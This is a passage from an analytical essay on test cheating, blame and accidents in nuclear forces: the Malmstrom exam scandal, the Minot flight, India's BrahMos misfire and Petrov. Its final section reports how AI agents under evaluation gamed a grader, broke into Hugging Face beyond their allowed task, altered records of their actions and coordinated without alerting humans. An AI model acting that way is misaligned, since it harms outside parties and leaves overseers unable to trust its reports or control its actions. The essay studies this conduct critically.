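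The number of officers under suspicion grew from 34 in the first announcement to 92 later in January and 100 by the end of March. Malmstrom had only about 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). A formal investigation reviewed 88 of the cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

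| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

Sixty-seven officers, about a third of the launch officers at Malmstrom, had obtained answers or other test information, some once and others many times. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that things could have gone very differently if even one person had spoken up.

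### Why 90 percent was not enough

Each month, every officer took three written tests of about 30 questions each and completed a session in a simulator. According to the Flathead Beacon, one subject was the handling of emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles. The pass mark was 90 percent.

In practice, officers thought they needed 100 percent. James said that in some cases a test score had been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who were not. Commanders used the scores this way partly because they had few other ways to compare officers. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, a thesis by an Air Force officer, points out that when a crew does everything right on alert, nothing visible happens. Squadrons also wanted high averages to show their superiors that they were ready for inspections.

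A good score could also reduce an officer's time in the underground control center. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that officers who became instructors went from eight alert tours a month to two. Missile officers tried to excel at alert duty so they could do less of it, whereas bomber pilots want to fly because they need hundreds of hours in the air to advance.

Requiring perfect scores is much harsher than it sounds. Suppose an officer answers each question correctly 99 percent of the time, and his mistakes are independent. He has about a 99 percent chance of passing all 36 tests in a year, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a perfect score on all of them. Even an excellent officer could not expect to meet this standard honestly for long, and if he saw colleagues meeting it, he had reason to suspect they were getting help.

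The Air Force's statement that nobody cheated to pass is probably right about most of the officers. In January 2014 James ordered the whole missile force to take another test. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that 97 of the first 100 people passed, which matched the historical average. But if 3 percent fail each test, an officer who takes 36 tests a year will fail about one a year on average. Strong officers might never fail, but a weaker officer could reasonably have worried about the pass mark too.

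### What the scores stopped showing

Instructors can use an exam to learn which officers need help and which subjects the whole force finds difficult. Suppose 30 percent of officers misunderstand a procedure. If nobody cheats, 30 percent will get a question about it wrong, and an instructor will know to teach it again. If a third of the officers have the answer in advance, only 20 percent will get it wrong, and the procedure will look less confusing than it is. The instructor also won't learn whether the officers who had the answer understand the procedure. An AI system trained to raise a test score can make the score misleading in a similar way.

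Cheating also made the tests worse. The Department of Defense review found that Air Force and Navy nuclear exams got harder when the results looked too good. Sailors said that if too many people passed, outsiders would conclude that the exam was not rigorous. So high scores, whether from studying or cheating, led to more obscure questions, which gave everyone another reason to cheat. The exams ended up measuring how well people memorized details that they would normally look up in a checklist.

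If commanders promote people for perfect scores, they will also promote a disproportionate number of cheaters, who then become instructors and eventually commanders. Some evidence suggests that this happened. *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, an Associated Press report in the Washington Examiner, quotes a crew member who called his squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters". About 60 percent of the officers who responded to the investigators' survey agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behavior. Instructors at Vandenberg, where new missile officers train, had led some students to expect help on tests at their first base.

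Inspections and an outside review did not reveal the problem either. Malmstrom failed an inspection in August 2013 because of mistakes in an exercise by the base's security forces, which were unrelated to the exams, as the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014) reported. When the wing was inspected again in October, inspectors found "zero errors or deficiencies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though the cheating may still have been going on. In April 2013 a panel of outside experts led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, had called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed". Burns (2014), in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*, reports that the serving chief of staff told other generals that nothing in the panel's findings suggested a larger hidden problem.

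Senior leaders took good results from the inspectors and the panel as evidence about the whole force, including parts that nobody had examined. Those results were not exactly wrong, since neither group was looking for cheating on exams.

### What the investigation found

Wilson assigned the investigation to Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, of the command that trains Air Force personnel. Fujii-Takamoto summarizes the report, which described a "zero defect" culture that began with the most senior leaders. These leaders wanted to eliminate all human error, so they kept testing people and closely supervised small decisions. Crews had learned that admitting a weakness could hurt their careers. Even training sessions had become evaluations, so crews had few places to make mistakes safely.

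The investigators also found that the rules on cheating were less clear than one would expect. Officers launch missiles as a team but took the exams alone, and crew commanders felt responsible for their deputies. Senior leaders praised integrity while, in the report's words, "tacitly condoning" people who took care of junior colleagues. The leaders also took each test as a group to check that the questions were fair before giving it to the crews, but many crew members thought the leaders were helping one another.

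Selznick's idea of goal displacement fits the Malmstrom case well. The squadrons had very few officers between the young crews and the lieutenant colonels in charge, and crew members felt more loyalty to one another than to their leaders or the organization. Protecting a friend's career had become an aim of the group. Co-optation seems to have played little part, since the Air Force had not brought in an outside group with its own agenda.

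Pressure from above cannot be the whole explanation, however. The missile wings at Minot and at F.E. Warren in Wyoming had much the same exams and the same demand for perfection, but the investigators found no cheating there. They may have missed some. Wilson said he had asked every crew member in the force about compromised tests and followed the evidence from the phones, which did not lead to other bases. But reporters pointed out that he had not searched phones at those bases, and officers had reason not to confess to something that could end their careers. Malmstrom's crews also expressed less confidence in the integrity of testing than crews at the other two bases, though crews at all three already knew about the scandal when they were surveyed.

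Wilson thought the cheating would probably not have happened without the four officers at its center. He may be right that they organized it and phones made it easy, but four officers could not have made 63 others accept answers. Three quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had presumably learned from older colleagues what was acceptable.

### Who was punished

Malmstrom's wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned, and the Air Force removed nine other leaders, nearly the entire operational chain of command below him. None had taken part in the cheating, but the Air Force faulted them for not supervising their crews. Lowther (2015) reports in *A year later* that 16 of the officers involved in misconduct received nonjudicial punishment, including a reprimand and loss of pay, and most of the others received milder administrative penalties. Four cases were still pending a year later.

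This outcome only partly fits Sagan's politics of blame. The Air Force blamed people other than the operators, ending the command careers of colonels who had not cheated. But the investigators had also found fault much further up the chain of command. The generals who had demanded perfection decided how to respond to the cheating, and according to the Washington Examiner, nobody above the wing was punished.

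Reporters asked Wilson how he could discipline leaders for lax supervision when investigators had complained of micromanagement. He answered that a commander should know what his crews are doing without directing their every action. This distinction is sensible. Both complaints could be true because commanders watched test scores and inspection results very closely, and so paid less attention to how their officers were getting those scores.

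### The flight from Minot, 2007

The Air Force had demanded more from its missile crews partly because of an earlier embarrassment in the bomber force. At the end of August 2007, airmen at Minot mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which carried them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody accounted for the warheads for 36 hours, although several people should have checked them. The Air Force's investigators called it an isolated incident and blamed an "erosion of adherence to weapons-handling standards" at both bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rectifying an “Isolated Incident”*.

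In March 2008 the Air Force learned of another mistake. An inquiry by Admiral Donald found that a depot in Utah had shipped four classified parts for Minuteman missiles to Taiwan in 2006, thinking they were helicopter batteries. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates removed the Air Force's secretary and its chief of staff, and asked James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, to lead a review. According to Fujii-Takamoto, Schlesinger's panel found that the nuclear mission had declined while the military concentrated on its wars and tried to save money.

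The Minot flight was a different kind of failure from the cheating at Malmstrom. There is no sign that anyone at Minot was trying to improve a score or gain anything by skipping a check. People had become careless about work that their superiors no longer seemed to value. Superiors at Malmstrom cared intensely, but about the wrong thing. Stricter checking was a good remedy for the carelessness at Minot, but it could make things worse among officers already afraid of making a mistake.

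Schlesinger's panel recommended more frequent and better inspections and a single command for the nuclear forces, and the Air Force adopted this approach enthusiastically. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No One “Knowingly” Made Bad Decisions* reports that in 2008 General Robert Kehler, whose command then ran the missiles, told airmen to "insist on perfection". Some 90 inspectors arrived at Malmstrom with his instructions to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer", the magazine reported. A former wing commander told Lowther that these inspections came when the missile wings were already short of people. Understaffed crews made mistakes, the mistakes led to tighter inspections, and preparing for the inspections took up more of the crews' time.

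The inspections added to a pressure for perfection that Fujii-Takamoto traces back to SAC, which the Air Force disbanded in 1992. A reader of Lowther's article who says he was a launch officer from 1973 to 1977 recalls that crews then called it "Management By Fear".

### When inspection becomes the mission

Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews in 2014. Assistant Secretary of Defense Madelyn Creedon and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta led the internal one. Larry Welch, whose panel had praised the force a year earlier, and retired admiral John Harvey led the independent one. Lowther, who had worked on the cheating investigation, writes that both reviews reached similar conclusions about the missile force's systemic problems, and that earlier reports had made many of the same recommendations.

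Welch and Harvey were much more critical than Welch's panel had been in 2013. They wrote that leaders demanded zero mistakes even in unimportant paperwork, mainly to avoid outside criticism, and that "micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission". After each failed inspection, someone added a procedure to prevent a repeat, and eventually the procedures took so much time that they made the mission less safe. Some units described their daily work to the reviewers in terms of what inspectors would check.

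The best example of Merton's argument in the review is the Personnel Reliability Program, which is supposed to ensure that people are fit to work with nuclear weapons. Over the years it had accumulated many record-keeping requirements. The Pentagon had removed most of the unnecessary ones, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had told his people to stop following the ones it had removed. Most commanders admitted that they kept up the extra work to protect themselves from inspectors, and that it did not make them more confident in their people.

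Some readiness figures also misled senior leaders. The Pentagon's data showed the units as fully staffed because every position was filled, while people in the field complained that too few colleagues were trained to do the work. Leaders also counted the missiles on alert and the submarines on patrol. Those numbers stayed good because crews gave up family time and training to meet them, so leaders could see from them that the force was doing its job, but not how close it was to being unable to do it.

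### The case for strict tests

A defender of the Air Force could reply that a high reliability organization should test strictly. The sailors on the *Enterprise* trained constantly, and nobody would want a launch officer who was unsure how to authenticate an order. After Malmstrom failed its inspection in August 2013, the commander of Air Force Global Strike Command said that inspections were "designed to be tough to pass", according to the command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection*. An inspection that everyone passes would reveal little, and the flight from Minot had shown the danger of lax standards.

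This is a good argument for difficult tests, but not for punishing people for every wrong answer. An officer at Malmstrom who revealed a weakness could lose a promotion, while nobody punished the carrier crews for a mistaken call. Wilson also acknowledged that the missile force relies on standard procedures, backup systems and officers who check each other, rather than on perfect individuals.

Crews do need to know some things perfectly. Air Force flight crews, for example, must memorize a short set of emergency steps, called "Bold Face", so they can carry them out in any conditions. Wilson told reporters that missile crews had no such list and that he planned to create one. This seems much better than expecting perfect answers to 90 questions a month, because officers can realistically master a short list and everyone can see why it matters.

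### What changed after 2014

The Air Force first made the monthly exams pass/fail, with 90 percent still required to pass. This removed the reward for scoring 100 percent rather than 95, so most of the officers who had cheated would have had no reason to, but anyone afraid of failing still had an incentive. Commanders could also no longer use the results to tell a barely competent officer from an excellent one, though the old scores were already unreliable for this.

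Later the missile wings replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session, where crews could make mistakes without being disqualified from duty. This is probably the better reform, because it lets instructors see weaknesses that officers have no reason to hide. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force also planned to give crews a standard list of up to 500 things they had to know and to evaluate them on a schedule like that of flight crews.

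By early 2015 the Air Force had shifted $160 million to the missile force and funded more than 1,100 additional positions in Global Strike Command. Lowther interviewed more than 50 people at the missile wings and was impressed by how quickly things were changing. He reports that the Air Force had carried out or was carrying out 98 percent of the recommendations from a program that had asked airmen what needed fixing. That percentage could become a target, because a recommendation can count as complete even if it hasn't changed how crews behave. Some experienced missile officers told him they worried that the next leaders would spend the money elsewhere.

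The Air Force is preparing to replace the Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel, and will have to operate both during the transition. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* assessed how well the Air Force was preparing operators, maintenance workers and security forces for the change. GAO recommended that the Air Force write a plan for managing the risks, including the difficulty of keeping the old missiles running, and the Pentagon agreed. If the transition leaves the wings short of trained people again, commanders could be tempted to respond to mistakes with more inspections, as they did after 2007.

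## India's accidental missile launch and safety in other nuclear states, 2022

An inspection can also lead directly to an accident. On 9 March 2022, while inspectors were auditing an exercise by an Indian Air Force missile unit, the unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have fought several wars with each other. Sagan developed his theory mainly from American records, so the launch can help check whether it fits another country.

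### The launch and the first explanations

The missile carried no warhead. According to The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* (2022), an opinion article by a former navy test pilot, it flew for about seven minutes and came down about 124 kilometers inside Pakistan, where it damaged a wall but hurt nobody. Reports differ on the launch site, which The Tribune puts near Ambala and The Quint near Sirsa.

Pakistan protested the next day. India did not explain the launch publicly until 11 March, when its Defense Ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during "routine maintenance", as Kimball reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. On 15 March the defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that the launch had happened during an inspection. The Wire noted that he did not repeat the ministry's claim of a malfunction. While announcing a review of the safety procedures, he called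 them "of the highest order", according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022).

The Air Force gave a fuller account two years later, in a reply to the Delhi High Court reported by The Economic Times. Cables called combat connectors link each missile to a junction box on its mobile launcher. Under procedures dating from March 2021, the convoy commander had to ensure all the connectors were disconnected before the launcher left for the inspection. He did not, and the officer in charge of the launcher then fired a missile. NDTV calls the event a simulation exercise, so the launcher officer probably thought he was only demonstrating a launch. One of the officers later dismissed says warnings about a live weapon appeared on the screen and others overrode them.

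NORAD had a similar problem in 1979, when it tested software on its live warning system. In both cases, people ran a drill on equipment that could produce the real result. Warnings are also less useful in a drill, because an operator who expects a simulation may think they are part of it.

### Three dismissals and a lawsuit

An air vice marshal led the official inquiry, which examined 16 witnesses. In August 2022 the government dismissed three officers for deviating from standard procedures. They were the group captain who commanded the unit, a squadron leader, and Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, the engineering officer. (The Tribune reported slightly different ranks.)

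The government removed them without a court martial, under a doctrine called the president's pleasure. The Quint's writer objected that such an inquiry exists to establish facts, and that only a court martial, where the accused can defend themselves, should pass sentence. According to MyInd's *BrahMos missile misfiring into Pakistan cost India ₹24 crores* (2023), the government later told the High Court that a court martial had been "inexpedient", partly because the evidence was sensitive.

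Sharma sued to get his job back. In March 2023 a government lawyer told the judges that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", The Wire reported, and the judges declined to suspend his dismissal while the case continued. Sharma says he followed the procedures and could not have stopped the launch. The Air Force calls this "completely false" and says he was inside the launcher watching.

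In October 2024, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), Sharma replied that the procedures did not make clear whether the combat crew or the operations officer had to disconnect the cables after a routine check. He also said that the commanding officer had briefed the crew on a mission with one missile, then changed it to three and told the operations officer but not Sharma. By April 2025 neither side had filed written arguments, and the judges postponed the case to September, according to the Delhi High Court's *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025).

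### How far up the blame went

Some of this looks like Sagan's politics of blame. The Tribune reports that the Air Force changed all its procedures for handling missiles in April 2022, four months before the government dismissed three men for departing from the old ones. Changing all of them seems odd if they were as good as the minister said. But almost any air force would tighten its rules after accidentally firing a missile into a neighboring country, so the changes alone do not prove that the old rules were unclear.

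The Air Force also blamed no one above the unit. Sharma accuses both the squadron leader and an air commodore, one rank above the group captain, of ignoring the warnings. The Air Force answers that the air commodore was not responsible for the unit's operations, and it dismisses the accusation as "conjectures". The Air Force is right not to blame him if he was only a spectator, but if the commander changed the demonstration to impress him, his presence helped cause the launch even if he never touched the controls.

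Staffing decisions higher up may have mattered too. An opinion piece in The Quint says that fighter pilots dominate the Indian Air Force and that pilots who can no longer fly often end up in missile units. Sharma complains that the service chose operations officers for the BrahMos without requiring relevant experience and trained them only briefly. Both accounts may be biased, since one is an opinion piece and Sharma wants his job back. If they are right, the Air Force was neglecting a mission its leaders did not see as central, much as the US Navy's leaders once neglected missile submarines.

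Other facts fit Sagan's argument less well. The government dismissed the unit's commander as well as the people at the controls. It also replaced its first explanation, a technical malfunction, with one that embarrassed the Air Force. But the new explanation helped the missile's reputation. India had agreed in January 2022 to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines, and a buyer would worry less about crew error than about a missile that could launch because of a malfunction.

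Outsiders cannot settle much of this, because India has not published the inquiry's report or either version of the procedures. Sharma's main defense would fail if the 2021 version clearly assigned the job of disconnecting the cables. Otherwise, the government punished officers partly for a fault in the rules. According to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, Pakistan demanded a joint investigation. That might have answered the question, but it would have given a rival a close look at an Indian weapon. India therefore had a legitimate reason for secrecy, though secrecy would also protect any superior who had been negligent.

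Some Pakistani commentators doubt that the launch was an accident. Kazmi stresses that Sharma called the missile a "live weapon". But people sometimes fire live weapons by accident, and nobody has shown what India would have gained by deliberately launching an unarmed missile that hit a wall.

### Waltz's case for confidence

Waltz, Sagan's opponent in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought that new nuclear states would look after their weapons. "They have every incentive to do so," he wrote, since no country wants to suffer retaliation because one of its warheads accidentally hit another country. Every nuclear state had started with crude forces, and all had kept control of them so far. His argument assumes only that leaders, even if they are not especially clever, care about very severe consequences.

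He also responded to worries about unstable governments. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), he concluded that governments are least likely to start nuclear programs where political control is hardest to maintain. Pakistan is an awkward case for this claim because its military has ruled directly for about half the country's history.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan replies that Waltz confuses what a rational state should do with what real states will do. An officer who handles a state's weapons does not automatically share the state's interest in safety. Military organizations have their own biases, routines and parochial interests, and Sagan thinks strong civilian control is the main check on them. Some new nuclear states have military governments, or civilian ones so afraid of a coup that they promote officers for loyalty instead of competence.

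Sagan's best example of bias is preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it becomes stronger. President Truman rejected such a war against the Soviet Union, but senior American officers kept recommending it in the early 1950s, and President Eisenhower had to reject it again. Sagan suspects that such officers would sometimes get their way in a country with weaker civilian leaders.

A Chinese missile test in October 1966 shows how interests within a state can increase the risk of an accident. Marshal Nie Rongzhen launched a missile 800 kilometers across China with a live nuclear warhead on board. He apparently understood the danger, but he wanted a public success to protect the weapons program from radicals during the Cultural Revolution, a violent political campaign. As head of a threatened program, he had a reason to fly a nuclear weapon over China's own people even though the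 country had strong incentives not to.

Even rewards for safety can make a system less safe. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

Waltz could still appeal to his general theory of international politics, which does not assume that states are rational. In that theory, states that do badly either imitate the successful ones or "fall by the wayside". Sagan points out that for a nuclear state, falling by the wayside means using its nuclear weapons. Learning by elimination works tolerably well for companies, but a nuclear state's failure would also harm its neighbors.

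The BrahMos launch partly supports each of their arguments. India had strong reasons not to hit Pakistan with a missile, but it did so because of a problem with a few cables. Waltz, however, was writing about nuclear warheads, which people may handle more carefully than an unarmed missile. He also expected nuclear weapons to make rivals cautious, and Pakistan did not fire back, though restraint was easier because the missile hit nothing important and the two countries were not in a crisis.

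### Small arsenals and what the American record can predict

Because American civilian control was strong, Sagan expected worse problems in other countries. This reasoning is sound for the political half of his theory but not for the half he took from Perrow. The United States had thousands of weapons, many ready to launch within minutes, so accidents caused by complexity and tight coupling were especially likely there. A country with weaker civilian control but only a few warheads, locked in a storeroom, might well be safer.

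If the risk of an accident grows in proportion to the number of weapons, a country with 100 weapons would have to be 100 times as careless with each one to run the same total risk as a country with 10,000. Waltz also thought a small force was enough for deterrence. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, which is critical of him, quotes his view that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one".

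Sagan accepts much of this. He advises new nuclear states not to copy the superpowers, and wants the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer states, with very small forces, weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft, and civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. He and Waltz disagree mainly about whether states will keep these arrangements. Officers who want a bigger budget or a faster response have reasons to oppose them, and leaders may side with those officers in a crisis, when hurried assembly and transport are most dangerous.

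India and Pakistan share a border, so they have also had only minutes to check a warning from the start, while the superpowers had hours in the bomber era. Storing warheads apart from missiles makes an accidental launch much less dangerous, but only if the other side believes they are stored that way. Pakistani radar operators tracking the BrahMos could not tell that it carried no warhead.

Short warning times also make leaders more likely to authorize subordinates to act on their own. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave Iraqi officers advance permission to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. In the same war, a soldier who saw a very large conventional explosion announced over an open radio that the Americans had "just nuked Kuwait". One of the officers Saddam had authorized could have made the same mistake.

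### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

Weak civilian control cannot explain every case in which an organization protects itself, because the Communist Party closely supervised the Soviet military. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

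General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, made the incident public in the 1990s and agreed that Petrov had acted correctly. Most of the other details come from Petrov's own interviews. He said he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, but admitted that he could not be sure. He also said that Votintsev first praised him and promised a reward, but that Petrov was then reprimanded for not keeping the log during the alarm. He never received the reward, and thought this was because honoring him would have meant punishing the influential people responsible for the faulty system.

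This fits Sagan's account of blame almost perfectly, which is a reason to be careful with it. Petrov knew firsthand that he was reprimanded, but he could only infer his superiors' reasons. He also denied the popular story that they forced him out of the army. The claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence, because several people above him would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

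The Soviet case shows that an organization can treat an officer badly even when he is right and the technology is wrong. If Petrov's account is accurate, other officers would have learned to fill in the log before questioning the satellites.

### India and Pakistan since 2025

Lewis and Tertrais wrote in 2019 that India and Pakistan both expect their leaders to make a nuclear decision collectively. Recent changes affect who controls the weapons before such a decision and how quickly they could be ready. In June 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks nuclear arsenals, reported that India's new missiles in sealed canisters can travel with their warheads attached and may carry them in peacetime once in service. Keeping warheads attached would make the force harder to destroy in a surprise attack but would remove the separation of warheads from missiles that Sagan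 recommends.

In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to make the army chief the head of all its armed forces. The amendment also created a commander of strategic forces, who must be from the army and is appointed by the prime minister on the army chief's recommendation. A single chain of command may reduce quarrels between the services, but it also leaves fewer senior people who can object without risking their careers, which would probably worry Sagan more.

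India and Pakistan fought a short conflict in May 2025, and details of an accident during it came out only in August 2026. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer during the fighting, said that a Harop, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into, had failed to find a Pakistani radar and run low on fuel. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), it came down on the Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear program. An Indian air marshal had said earlier that India did not target the hills. Chauhan called that statement correct, and it was, but it left out that an Indian weapon had probably hit them. Storing warheads apart from missiles would not have prevented this accident, and a Pakistani officer could reasonably have mistaken it for an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

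## AI agents and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

The people who handled nuclear weapons brought their own ambitions and loyalties to the job, whereas an AI agent gets whatever aims it has from its training. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI did not discover the break-in until a week later.

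### How an agent learns a goal

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Developers first train the model on a lot of text. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and a grader, often a program, scores each attempt. The training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. In an evaluation, developers normally record the score but don't train the model on it.

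Training adjusts the model according to its score, whatever the developers intended. Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times, and a mistake in the setup has made the task impossible. In 998 attempts the model works honestly and scores zero, but in two it finds a hidden copy of the answer and scores one. Training then strengthens only the cheating. The developers wanted a model that solves problems, but it may learn to do whatever gets its work marked correct. This is a learned goal, meaning one an AI system acquires through training, whether or not anyone intended it. On ordinary tasks, this goal is hard to distinguish from the intended one because solving the problem also earns the mark.

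OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a real example in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Its written reasoning included a brief doubt about whether this was allowed: "but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

### The break-in

The evaluation was called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it left out some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

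The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

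On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag, so they set out to learn how the grader worked and to fool it.

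On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had exposed online. Hundreds of agents joined the next day, and by 12 July they controlled parts of the company's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of it did not check how they got the flags, so they could have earned full marks with the flags they had on the first night.

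### What the agents pursued

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They did not check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
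| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face described the break-in as an attempt to steal answers, and OpenAI described it similarly. Most agents did mention solutions, but about 60 of the 100 seemed mainly to want to understand the grader. An agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to continue.

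Like the officers at Malmstrom who traded exam answers, the agents pursued a score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure. They were also trying to satisfy a requirement that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. This mistake was reasonable because the public version of ExploitGym does penalize flags obtained in the wrong way, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong.

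### Cooperation and concealment

The agents divided up the work, and one sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. They developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or asking others to wait, but some ignored these and overwrote one another's work.

These agents shared their information freely, whereas Sagan would expect rival units to guard it. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn about the grader. When one hesitated, another urged it to "please honor commit". The sacrifice was often small, however, because many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their scores by seeing the flag. One judged its prospects "maybe already near zero".

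At least 20 percent of the agents showed an interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in doing so in small tests. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automatic grader, whereas whoever altered the evidence at Malmstrom in 1962 wanted to deceive higher authorities. However, a few agents attached innocent-looking descriptions to malicious files, which could have misled people at Hugging Face.

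OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Unless those transcripts differ from the logs, OpenAI's claim is too strong.

No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so, including one that decided it was not its task to report exposed passwords. Some agents objected to particular actions. One refused to join an attack it recognized as malicious, and another, which had itself found the Hugging Face passwords, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data.

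### Two readings of the agents' conduct

On one reading, the agents had aims of their own. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

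These habits also predated the July test: agents had been leaving one another notes since May, while training on unrelated tasks. OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. A model that brings such habits to a new test has learned something that applies beyond that test.

On the other reading, the agents were carrying out a badly specified task with great persistence. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

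OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and it gave some agents enough computing time to run for days. The agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code at Hugging Face but went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. After the incident, OpenAI found that running agents with the instructions and software its customers use could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. Agents with firm aims of their own would presumably be harder to restrain.

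The impossible tasks explain what triggered the attack better than they explain the agents' goal. Calling the task badly specified is also a stretch, because its rules prohibited the attack and many agents knew this. The training was specified worse, since cheating had earned high scores there. The evidence fits a learned goal of getting the task marked as passed, strong enough to override instructions, together with a habit of helping other agents.

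There is much less evidence that the agents had an aim that would outlast the test. One leading coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once other agents found nothing there connected to their tasks, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

### What would tell the readings apart

Developers could run the same agents on tasks known to be solvable, or give the agents an easy way to report a broken task and stop. If the break-ins ended, the impossible tasks were probably the main cause. Developers could also tell the agents that a correct flag is enough. An agent that is only trying to pass should then submit its flag and finish, while one with further aims might keep collecting passwords. OpenAI could first check its existing records to see whether agents with solvable tasks joined the attack as readily as the others once they found the message board.

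The main research model is the best subject for these experiments, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope of the investigation also left out how training had produced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations of such questions in July.

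Critics on LessWrong also objected that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, since this public OpenAI model had played a small part in the attack. One wrote that this method "would fail catastrophically" if the models were scheming together. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They used the model because they had too much material to read themselves, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore less certain than their count of the agents on the message board.

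### What OpenAI knew, and when

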